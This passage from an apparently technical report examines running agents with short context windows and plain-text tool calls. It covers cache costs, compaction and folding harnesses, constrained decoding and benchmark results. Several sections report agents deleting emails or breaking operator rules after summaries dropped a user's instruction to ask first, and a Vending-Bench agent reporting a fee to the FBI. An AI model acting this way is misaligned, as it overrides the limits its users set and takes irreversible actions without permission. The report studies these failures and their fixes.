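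The cost does matter to people who run many agents at once, because the agents can share the model's weights but each needs its own cache. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, of which the weights of Llama 3 8B take 16. The rest holds 59 caches of 8,192 tokens or 3 of 131,072. Keeping a thousand agents in memory would take 17 H100s with the short window, at $65 an hour, and 334 with the long one, at $1,286 an hour. Four-bit caches would reduce the long-window requirement to 72 H100s, at $277 an hour. Even without them, the long window costs about $1.30 per agent per hour, much less than a human worker. A criminal group with a small budget might have to run fewer agents or give them shorter records, but the expense would be minor for a company or a state.

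People with old or modest hardware notice the computing demands of a longer window most, and many of them are students and hobbyists who want to read a long document in private. Each token takes the same computing resources for them as for someone who runs an agent, and they have less reason to work on reducing that load. An agent's harness can keep each prompt short, as Du and colleagues' remedy does, but a reader who wants to ask about a whole book often can't.

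A developer could deliberately make long texts use more memory, for example by giving each query head its own keys and values again, which would quadruple the cache of Llama 3 8B. Rounding the stored numbers from 16 bits to four would cancel that increase without any training.

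## Experiments on agents kept in short windows

Someone who downloads a model with a short window can also keep the window and write a harness that works within it. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, provide the cleanest measurement of how well this works. They ran one open-weight model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, as an agent with windows of 32,768 and 327,680 tokens, and compared several harnesses at the shorter length.

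### One model with two windows

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. BrowseComp-Plus contains research questions that take many searches through a fixed collection of web documents, and the team kept 150 of the questions for testing. SWE-Bench Verified contains 500 problem reports from real software projects, and the agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

With the simplest harness, which keeps the whole history in the window, the long-window agent solved 47.8 percent of the research questions and 55.2 percent of the coding tasks, while the short-window agent solved 28.6 and 43.6 percent. Cutting the window to a tenth reduced the number of research questions solved by 40 percent and the number of coding tasks solved by 21 percent. The short-window agent made only 3.8 tool calls per research question, compared with 10.8 for the long-window agent, probably because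 search results soon filled its window.

The team then tried harnesses that shorten the history, and repeated the tests after reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks many times and becomes more likely to repeat choices from successful attempts.

| Harness | Window | Research, untrained | Research, trained | Coding, untrained | Coding, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
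| Full history | 327,680 | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Full history | 32,768 | 28.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Summaries | 32,768 | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Folding | 32,768 | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| Folding, with rewards designed for it | 32,768 | – | 62.0 | – | 58.0 |

Adding summaries without changing the weights recovered about half of the loss. After training, the agent with summaries came within three points of the equally trained long-window agent on both sets of tasks.

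Folding, the team's own method, scored highest, but this is weak evidence that a short window can be better than a long one. The best folding agent trained with extra rewards that the long-window agent did not get. When both trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, folding scored 2.7 points higher in research and one point lower in coding. Each research score, based on 150 questions, also has a standard error of about four points. A trained agent with 32,768 tokens therefore seems to perform about as well as one with ten times as many.

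### Ways to work in a short window

In the oldest remedy, truncation with notes, the harness shows the model only the most recent part of the history, and the model can save facts in a file or database and look them up later. This fails if the model doesn't write down a fact before it leaves the context window, or never checks its notes.

With compaction, the harness has the model replace its history with a summary, as in the invoice job, whenever the token count reaches a threshold. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026, in *ACM*) describe two versions, ReSum and ACON. ReSum writes an ordinary paragraph, while ACON fills in named fields such as open questions. They estimate that either can be added to any model with a few hundred lines of code.

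Folding lets the model control when its history is shortened. It can call a tool named "branch" to open a separate working space for a sub-task, starting with a copy of the main thread. When the sub-task is finished, the model calls "return" with a short message. The harness then deletes the branch and adds only the message to the main thread. In the invoice job, for example, reading the file and running the tests took 2,340 tokens. In a branch, that work could be reduced to a 60-token message with the location of the faulty line. The harness can also reset the KV cache to the point where the branch began, so it doesn't have to process the main thread again.

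Other harnesses rebuild the window from scratch. In *IterResearch* (2025), each round starts with the question, a report that the model keeps updating, and the latest action with its result. *MarkovSim* (2026) applies a similar idea to building computer simulations, where each step can take many attempts. Its harness keeps a folder for every step that records each attempt and why it failed. The window holds the plan for the current step and the paths to the relevant folders, so its contents don't grow with the length of the job.

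*AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model edit its own history at every step. Along with its next action, the model specifies a range of past steps and writes a summary to replace them. The summary can preserve details if the range covers only the latest step, while one sentence may be enough for a whole line of inquiry. In one example, the agent replaced eleven steps of failed searching with the conclusion that the approach was a dead end.

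Some methods train the model to maintain a compact memory. In MEM1, as Li and colleagues describe it, the model writes an updated internal state with every action, and the harness discards everything else. MemAgent reads a long text in pieces, carrying only the question and its latest memory from one piece to the next. Both methods use reinforcement learning, and their tests have mainly involved finding facts in documents, which is simpler than most agent work.

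In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the harness keeps the long text out of the model's window by storing it as a variable in a running Python session. It gives the model the variable's name, and the model can then write code to print a few lines, search for a word, or cut the text into pieces. The model can also call a copy of itself on each piece, save the answers in other variables, and combine them. A model with a 4,096-token window could go through a 500,000-token archive this way, seeing only a small part at a time.

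The harness has to limit how much the code prints, or a single command with long output would fill the window. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reproduces the model's instructions, which state that the program cuts off output after about 20,000 characters. That is around 5,000 tokens, so a model with a 4,096-token window would need a lower limit.

| Method | What the model sees | What it requires |
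|---|---|---|
| Truncation with notes | Recent history and any notes it looks up | Harness only |
| Compaction | Summary and everything since | Harness only, though training helps |
| Branch and return | Main thread, results of finished branches, current branch | Harness only, though training helps a lot |
| State rebuilt by rule (*MarkovSim*) | Current step, its plan, paths to records | Harness only |
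| State rebuilt around a report (*IterResearch*) | Question, report, latest result | Harness, with reinforcement learning |
| Folding at every step (*AgentFold*) | Question, summaries, latest step | Harness and supervised fine-tuning |
| Learned memory (MEM1, MemAgent) | Question, memory, latest input | Harness and reinforcement learning |
| Recursive calls | Question, names of variables, short printouts | Harness only, though training helps |

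### What training adds, and its price

Sun and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach the model to fold well. It raised the success rate but also led the model to do bulky work in the main thread and to stay in a branch after finishing the sub-task. The share of coding runs that finished within the token limit fell from 78 to 61 percent.

Their remedy changes the reward of individual tokens. In the ordinary method, the model attempts each task eight times. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, and every token gets a training weight of

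(reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Tokens from successful attempts get a weight of 1.7, which makes them more likely, and tokens from failed attempts get −0.6. The new method subtracts 1 from the reward of tokens in the main thread whenever that thread takes up more than half the window, except in turns that open a branch. In a successful attempt, this lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so training discourages those tokens as if the attempt had failed. A smaller penalty applies to branches that stray from their sub-task. Rewards cannot fall below 0, so the penalties have no effect on failed attempts.

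With these penalties, 96 percent of coding runs finished in time. The main thread averaged under 9,000 tokens on both sets of tasks, although a research run processed more than 100,000 in total. A further test combined up to 50 easy questions into one task. The agent opened an average of 32.6 branches to answer all 50, though it had trained on tasks with at most ten questions.

The training took 50 steps, each with 32 tasks and eight attempts per task, or 12,800 attempts in total. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 1.3 billion tokens. Updating the weights would take about 440 H100-hours, or $1,700. This estimate is scaled from NExtLong's hours, as before, and leaves out attention. Producing the attempts also takes computing time, often more than the updates, so the whole run probably costs several thousand dollars, close to the price of lengthening a small model's window. The training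 also requires hundreds of tasks whose results a program can check.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own summaries can also go wrong. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, point out that a summary determines what the model sees next. If training makes the summaries slightly worse, later decisions rest on worse information, rewards fall, and the next update may damage the summaries further. Summaries also make up a small share of the tokens, so they receive little of the training signal. The team therefore trains summaries and actions separately and penalises the model for behaving differently with a summary than with the full history. Training on a sample of the turns reduces the computation, and the whole method ran 5.19 times as fast.

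Supervised fine-tuning avoids these problems. Even the most advanced models could not reliably write the required output from instructions alone, so Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on example runs from larger open-weight models. They first removed steps in the wrong format and runs with too many errors. The resulting agent scored 36.2 percent on BrowseComp, a harder set of questions about the open web, against 30.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

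The agent's window held an average of 3,500 tokens at the start of a run and about 7,000 after 100 turns, while an agent that kept its whole history needed over 84,000 more. The short-window agent's accuracy was still improving when the team raised the limit to 256 turns. In runs of 500 turns, its window mostly stayed below 20,000 tokens. An average of 7,000 tokens would just fit in an 8,192-token window, but a single long web page would not, so a harness for a model with that window would have to split pages.

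By 2026, small models could improve substantially through changes to the harness alone. Li and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B two tools, one that replaces recent history with a summary and saves the original to disk, and one that searches the saved text. The tools raised the model's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 57.0 to 63.5 percent without training. They then had a much larger model mark the points in example runs where a summary would have helped or was premature, and trained the small model on the corrected runs, which raised its score to 72.7 percent. The gains on SWE-Bench Verified were smaller, from 48.9 to 50.8 percent with the tools and to 53.0 percent after training.

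These agents had windows of 128,000 tokens, so the experiment measures how much improved memory management helps when the window is already large. A better harness can't help a model that fails before its window is full, and Li and colleagues also note that much smaller models often lose coherence after a few turns.

### A vending machine run on 30,000 tokens

Agents can fail at long tasks for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business that started with $500 and paid $2 a day in fees. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and restock the machine. It saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes. A typical run used about 25 million tokens.

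The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average net worth of $2,218, more than the $844 reached by the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed, usually because the agent assumed a delivery had arrived when it was due, tried to restock too early, and misread the resulting error. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its tool calls in prose and made no valid call for about 1,300 messages.

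A larger memory did not prevent these failures. The team gave GPT-4o mini histories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with longer histories. There were only five runs per setting and results varied widely, so this doesn't show that short histories are better, though it fits the evidence that accuracy declines on long inputs.

Backlund and Petersson also compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling. The correlation across nine models was 0.167, and they concluded that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns. That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even this would not prove that a full memory causes failure, since a model's pace of work affects both dates. The records of individual runs are better evidence.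 In them, agents drew wrong conclusions from emails they had just read, which a longer window would not have corrected.

These scores are out of date because the models are from 2024 and early 2025. Agents in 2026 regularly work through tasks that fill their context windows many times.

### Compaction in current products

Developers of agents with very long windows also rely on compaction, because a long enough task fills any window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the code editor Cursor mostly handle a full window by summarizing it in some form. Most such harnesses start compaction when the window is 90 to 95 percent full. Anthropic offers compaction as a service to other developers, and says clearing old tool results alone improved its score on an internal search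 test by 29 percent. Cursor includes summaries in the reinforcement learning of its own model, Composer. A person with a short-window model can start from a free harness that includes compaction, such as OpenCode.

Salle and colleagues used OpenCode to test how much frequent compaction harms leading models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on long tasks such as reproducing the results of machine learning papers and rebuilding a program without its source code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each performed about the same at every threshold, and GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

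The team tested only three papers, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed small effects. 160,000 tokens is also 39 times Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens. The shortest history in any of the experiments above was the 10,000 tokens given to GPT-4o mini, so any estimate of performance at 4,096 tokens is an extrapolation. However, the result for GPT-5.4 suggests that a capable model can repeatedly lose most of its history without losing track of its task.

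Salle and colleagues attribute this largely to the tasks. The goal never changes, and most of the agent's progress is in files it can read again. Tasks whose answer depends on most of a long text are much harder for such an agent. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which an agent using GPT-5 with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where almost every line of the input matters. Recursive calls suit that kind of task better, since the original text stays available in full.

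### How often a short window forces a summary

An agent with a shorter window has to summarize more often. In the invoice job, compaction left 720 tokens in the window and freed 3,376. If every compaction left 720 tokens, a task that produces 100,000 tokens would need about 30 compactions with a window of 4,096 tokens and about three with a window of 32,768.

Each compaction can lose information. Ye and colleagues give the example of a detail that has a 1 percent chance of disappearing whenever the model rewrites its summary. The detail has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 rewrites. By the same arithmetic, it would have a 74 percent chance of surviving 30 compactions and a 97 percent chance of surviving three.

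The share of rules lost does not seem to stay constant from one summary to the next. In the program-rebuilding task, Salle and colleagues told agents not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of these three rules, so about 69 percent survived. After ten compactions, 36 percent survived, whereas losing the same share each time would have left less than 3 percent. Differences between models probably explain much of this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped only half a rule on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped nearly all three.

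### Instructions that disappear

Summaries lose some kinds of information much more often than others. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given instructions before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent needs to know the goal to continue and can often reconstruct it from its files, but a prohibition may appear only in the deleted text.

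In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent still follows a user's rule after its context is compacted into a summary. They asked an agent built on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until the user gave permission. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction at 100,000 tokens and a neutral message to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of those sessions. The summary had omitted the rule in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails.

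The experiment imitates a reported case. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe real incidents in which compaction discarded a user's restrictions and agents then took destructive actions.

Across a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17 percent of such rules on average. When the harness kept just the last five turns, almost none of the rules planted at the start survived. In one set of tool-using sessions, about 90 percent of the rules survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer survived as it grew. This favours short windows, because each summary then covers less text.

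However, a short window also leaves less room for the summary, which has the opposite effect. In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), cutting the summary from 300 words to 15 lowered the share of rules that survived from 88 to 23 percent and raised violations from 7 to 28 percent. Which effect is larger at 4,096 tokens probably depends on how the harness divides the window.

Chen's main experiment tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. No model broke a rule while the rule was in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30 percent of trials overall, ranging from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When GLM-5.1 worked from a summary written by DeepSeek's model, it broke the rules in 53 percent of trials on a subset of the rules, so its earlier result was mainly due to the quality of its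 own summaries.

After these losses, violations of company policies rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of norms that models often follow without instruction, such as not revealing a customer's private data, rose by only 6. A short window therefore weakens the controls an operator adds after release more than those a developer trains into the model.

An operator can prevent most of these violations by keeping the rules out of the text that the harness summarises. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. Adding the rules back after every compaction reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens, roughly 1 percent of a 4,096-token window. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the user's rules and attach them to each summary, which preserved over 90 percent of the rules.

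Operators who don't know about the problem will not take these steps, and a short window makes them run into it more often. Their agents may keep working after losing the instruction to ask first. The problem doesn't affect someone who wants an agent to do harm, because they wouldn't give it that instruction.

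## Experiments on tool use without a built-in interface

An agent that can keep track of its task through thirty summaries still can't make progress if its harness can't read its commands. In Vending-Bench, o3-mini had this problem with its commands when it began describing its tool calls in prose. A model with no tool-call tokens and no training in structured output might fail this way all the time.

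A tool call is only text. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes the model as producing the call token by token, in the same sequence as the rest of its answer. The call can be worded in any way that the harness can recognise.

### One command written three ways

In step 2 of the invoice job, the agent runs the tests. It could write that command in any of these forms:

| Form | What the model writes | How the harness finds the command |
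|---|---|---|
| Tool-call tokens | An opening token, then `{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "pytest test_invoice.py"}}`, then a closing token | Takes the text between the two tokens and reads it as JSON |
| JSON requested in the prompt | `{"action": "bash", "command": "pytest test_invoice.py"}` | Reads the whole answer as JSON and looks up "command" |
| Shell command in a marked block | A sentence of explanation, then `pytest test_invoice.py` between markers that the prompt specifies | Searches for the markers and takes what stands between them |

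In each case the harness passes the same 22 characters to the same shell. In *You Could've Invented Claude Code*, Nader builds a working agent on the JSON form with a short shell script. The script stops if it can't find an action in the answer, so one formatting mistake ends the run.

In *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues have the model put its command in a marked block, which a one-line pattern can find. If an answer doesn't contain exactly one command, the harness replies with an example of the correct format, and the model tries again. The first version of their agent is about 50 lines long. They advise trying a different style of marker with small or open-weight models, some of which are less flexible about format.

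The marked block also suits long edits, because code inside it needs no escaping. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (Czapla, 2026) quotes a similar point from OpenAI's GPT-5 launch: even models with good JSON training become more likely to make a mistake when the argument is hundreds of lines of code.

### From ReAct to actions written as code

Language models used tools through pattern matching before they had a trained interface for it. In 2022 Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", in which the model writes a thought, then an action, and the harness returns an observation. The actions were short lines of text, such as a search term in square brackets. The models had no training in tool use and learned the format from a few worked examples in the prompt. The programming course *Build an agent from scratch* still teaches this loop as the basis of an agent.

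The first GPT-4 agents worked in much the same way. Auto-GPT, the best known, appeared in March 2023 and prompted GPT-4 to answer in JSON. OpenAI did not offer function calling, a tool interface its models were trained to use, until June of that year. GPT-4 was unreliable over long tasks, but it could write commands that a program could read.

Other developers had the model write its actions as programs. One block of Python can open three files, print only the lines that mention rounding and run the tests, which would otherwise take several separate calls. Models are trained on far more Python than tool-call JSON, so this format uses a skill they already have.

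Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, gave three models 65 bug reports from real software projects and let each model try every bug ten times with each of six sets of tools. One set had only a shell, one added separate tools for searching, viewing and editing files, and one replaced all tool calls with blocks of Python. Each model fixed about the same share of bugs whichever set it used. The Python agents took 41.6 percent fewer steps and used 56.3 percent fewer tokens than those with only a shell, a large reduction for a model with a short context window.

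### A coding agent with only a shell

The team behind the SWE-bench coding tests tried the simplest design at scale with mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of Python at its core and gives the model only a shell. According to the project's own description, *Mini SWE Agent*, it doesn't need a model's tool-calling interface, so it can run "with literally any model". Lieret and colleagues report that an agent built this way, with commands parsed from text, solves up to 74 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a few points below highly optimised agents of the time.

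Scores have since risen a good deal. With mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0 percent of the problems in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), last updated on September 1, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4 percent and the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B solved 86.0 percent. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark because the best models now solve nearly all the problems.

Vals AI doesn't specify which version of mini-SWE-agent it ran, so these newer scores may not show how well models work with text commands. According to SWE-bench, version 1 parsed commands from text, while version 2 uses tool calls, and their results shouldn't be compared directly. The 74 percent is therefore the safer figure for an agent without a tool interface, though it comes from the best models of late 2025 and is probably too low for those of 2026.

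The Vals AI results show that a model needs very little besides a shell. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6 percent of the problems with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4 percent with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6 percent with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8 percent with Claude Code. The runs probably differed in settings as well as tools, so the small harness may not be better, but it clearly isn't much worse.

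Developers can still use text commands instead of tool calls. EvalScope, a free testing program, offers the same agent loop in two versions. One uses tool calls, and the other looks for a marked block in the model's text. The second is the recommended version for models without function calling.

### Yes and no in place of JSON

A shell suits programmers' work, but many agents choose from a fixed list of tools. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) had models make that choice without JSON. They describe each tool in ordinary language in the prompt and ask the model to think briefly, then list every tool with YES or NO beside it. A simple program runs the tools marked YES, and a second call to a model writes the reply to the user.

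They compared this with the built-in interfaces of ten models, using messages to two invented services, a music venue's customer service with seven tools and a mental health service with eight. A trial counted as correct only if the model picked exactly the right set of tools. Over 6,400 trials, accuracy was 69.1 percent with built-in calls and 87.5 percent with the YES/NO list. Open-weight models improved from 58.7 to 84.8 percent and closed models from 79.6 to 90.2 percent. Kimi K2 improved from 40 to 90 percent.

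DeepSeek R1, which had no built-in tool interface in these tests, chose correctly 94.1 percent of the time, about as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the same list. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, whose own interface allowed only one call at a time, reached 90.9 percent.

However, the checklist also makes the model consider every tool, whereas a built-in interface lets it name one and stop. Built-in calls failed more often on the 14 of 32 messages that required several tools at once, so some of the gain probably comes from the checklist and not from dropping JSON. The experiments also had only one turn, and none of the tools took arguments. In the invoice job, for example, a YES could start the tests but couldn't specify which line to change.

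The list cut the average input from 1,070 tokens to 563, because the built-in interfaces add long tool definitions to the prompt. The difference is about an eighth of a 4,096-token window.

### How a program forces valid output

Constrained decoding eliminates format errors. The developer first writes the format as a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable string. Roitman explains that software can then turn a simple grammar into a state machine, in which each state represents a point in the output and determines what may come next. For each state, the software checks every token in the vocabulary once and stores a mask of which ones are allowed.

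While the model runs, the program looks up the mask for the current state and sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. Softmax then gives those tokens a probability of zero. The program picks one of the remaining tokens, moves to the next state and repeats. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t and Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens, each allowed token gets the new probability

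p′(t) = p(t) / Z

This requires only the model's score for each token in its vocabulary. A company that sells access to the model can withhold those scores, but anyone who runs the model from its weights already computes them at every step.

Suppose the invoice agent has written `{"tool": "` and the grammar allows two names, `run_tests` and `read_file`, each made of two tokens. The model gives `run` a probability of 0.45 and `read` 0.30, and spreads the other 0.25 over tokens that fit neither name. The allowed tokens add up to Z = 0.75, so dividing by Z raises `run` to 0.60 and `read` to 0.40. After `run`, the grammar allows only `_tests`, so the program picks it even if the model gave it a probability of 0.1 because a nonexistent tool's name was more likely. After `read`, the model gives `_file` 0.9, which the mask raises to 1. The harness receives `run_tests` 60 percent of the time and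 `read_file` 40 percent.

Without the mask, the model would have written `run_tests` with probability 0.45 × 0.1, or 4.5 percent, and `read_file` with probability 0.30 × 0.9, or 27 percent. Everything else would have been invalid. A valid answer would therefore have been six times as likely to be `read_file` as `run_tests`, yet with the mask the model writes `run_tests` more often. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this kind of masking myopic, because it checks only whether the next token breaks a rule. A harness that discarded invalid answers and retried would get `read_file` 86 percent of the time, after about three attempts on average.

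Still, the mask made both valid answers more likely than they were in a single free attempt. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that this holds in general. The probability of a valid answer under the mask is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values at each step, and no Z exceeds 1. For `read_file`, that gives 0.27 / (0.75 × 0.9) = 0.40. The mask therefore can't make the correct answer less likely, as long as the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same.

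### What the mask costs in time

JSON allows nested brackets to any depth, which a simple state machine can't track, so the program also has to keep a stack of open brackets. XGrammar, a widely used program for this, works out in advance which tokens are acceptable or unacceptable whatever the stack contains, and checks only the rest during generation. According to *XGrammar-2* (2026), this brings the extra time close to zero for grammars that don't change.

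Constrained decoding can take much longer with complicated grammars, such as those of whole programming languages. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reports tasks on which a leading program timed out. The paper's method groups tokens that the grammar treats alike, which reduces the overhead by a factor of 9 to 45.

Hosted services can be slower than a private set-up. In February 2026, Czapla found that Anthropic's strict mode took half a minute to prepare the grammar for a single tool and accepted at most 20 tools. With 15 tools, preparation took a minute and the answer took twice as long as usual. Someone running downloaded weights can prepare the grammar once and reuse it.

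### Does a forced format make models reason worse?

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that asking for JSON lowered accuracy on school mathematics by up to 27.3 percentage points, and that stricter formats lowered it further. Dottxt, a company that develops constrained decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair because the two conditions differed in more than the format. Researchers have since tried to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding, and they still disagree.

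Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, and compared the same prompt with and without a mask. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Recent closed models lost almost no accuracy, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better when the prompt asked for a format.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) tested three models on 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON did little harm to any of them, but enforcing it with a grammar lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. A month earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found no such loss. When they kept the prompt and the expected format the same, eleven open-weight models did as well or better with the format enforced. On a task that requires joining the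 last letters of several names, enforcement raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 60.7 to 66.1 percent and Qwen3.5-9B's from 86.8 to 89.9 percent.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues treats the reasoning as fixed and covers only the answer that follows. A grammar applied from the first token also constrains the reasoning, so a model that would have worked through the problem before starting its formatted answer can no longer do so. This may explain Llama's results. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports a clear case with GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. When the interface forced it to answer hard mathematics problems through a function call, it wrote only the arguments. Its accuracy fell to 10 percent, and its typical output shrank from 752 tokens to 328.

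The remedy is to let the model think in ordinary text and apply the format afterward. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by using a second call only to reformat the answer or by letting the model reason before writing it. ReAct, mini-SWE-agent and Natural Language Tools all let the model write free text before the command. A harness that uses a grammar can do the same by applying the grammar only when the command begins.

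The timing also matters because, as *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out, a model can't write the markers that open a tool call if a JSON grammar for the final answer is active from the start. The agent then can't use its tools at all.

### Valid commands that are still wrong

A mask guarantees only the form of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that it doesn't ensure that the output ends, since a text field can run on until the token limit. A grammar can restrict a file name to files that exist, but the agent may still choose the wrong file, or replace a correct line with a faulty one in valid JSON.

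Blocking a bad command can also hide the mistake. Czapla found that when an OpenAI model tried to call a forbidden tool named `read_secret`, the constraint tended to turn the attempt into a valid but pointless call that passed the text `read_secret("2026")` to a tool for reading web pages. A harness without the constraint would have rejected the forbidden call and given the model the reason.

A mask that enforces a grammar also can't replace instructions in the prompt. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) says that the technique needs no change to the prompt, which is true of the algorithm. But Lee and colleagues left unchanged prompts out of their experiments because models produced incoherent output when a grammar was applied and the prompt didn't mention a format.

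### What an untrained interface costs, by model size

In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison for small models. They tested each model on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, once through its built-in interface and once with the tools described in an ordinary prompt. The leaderboard checks whether a model picks the right functions and fills in their arguments correctly, and its "live" part uses functions that users contributed.

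| Model | Live, built-in | Live, prompted | Other, built-in | Other, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 53.0 | 53.2 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 74.6 | 73.6 | 83.0 | 65.3 |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 30.0 | 62.5 | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 81.5 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 75.5 | 78.3 | 88.8 | 89.7 |

The Qwen models scored almost the same without the built-in interface, except that the 1.7B model lost nearly 18 points on the second set. That model scored 84.0 when it handled the tool calls in a conversation separate from the rest of the agent's text, so a better prompt and harness made up the loss. Phi-4 Mini did much better without its built-in interface, which suggests the interface was badly matched to the test.

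Model size affected scores far more than the interface did. Google's Gemma-3 models, prompted in a separate conversation, scored 24 percent at 1B parameters, 82 percent at 4B and 91 percent at 12B on the second set. Rounding the weights to about four bits, which lets a 12B model fit on a consumer graphics card, cut the 12B score to 69 percent, though Qwen-3 8B's score did not drop when it could reason before answering.

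In long tasks, a plain interface seems to reduce weaker models' reliability more than their average score. Xu and colleagues measured how often nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, separate tools for searching and editing raised this rate from 2.0 to 9.4 percent, compared with a shell alone. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only one to three points. Model size also has a large effect when commands are plain text. SWE-bench (2025) ran mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 and its smaller versions in August 2025, when the agent still parsed commands from text. GPT-5-mini scored only about five points below GPT-5, while GPT-5-nano scored roughly half as high as GPT-5. Much of that drop must come from weaker programming, not from the format.

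Training a model on one tool interface can make it worse at using another. Willison (2026) relays a report from July that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add invented fields when they call the edit tool of Pi, an independent coding agent. Older Claude models did not do this. Armin Ronacher, who noticed the problem, suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models too closely on the edit tool in its own product.

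For models of about 4B parameters and more, the lack of a built-in interface seems to lower scores on single calls by a few points at most, and sometimes not at all. Models between 1B and 2B can lose more, depending on the prompt, but many of them are too weak to be useful agents anyway. These figures may understate the loss for models with no tool training at all, because Qwen-3 and most of the others had learned to call tools before the experiments and could use that skill when prompted. A developer who left out such training would probably get a less reliable agent, but anyone with the weights could add it by fine-tuning.

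## Experiments that trained models to call tools and carry out long tasks

Someone who downloads a model without tool training can supply the training themselves. The cost depends on which of two skills the model lacks. One is producing a correct call, which means picking the right tool and filling in its arguments in the format the harness requires. The other is finishing a task that takes dozens of calls, where the model has to read results, detect its own mistakes and choose the next step.

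A model can be good at calling tools but bad at carrying out long tasks. *GENESISFUNC* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gets 89.9 percent of calls right on the curated part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. But the same model completes only 3.4 percent of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026). Those tasks include compiling programs, configuring systems and training small models, all through text commands.

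### What training on calls changes

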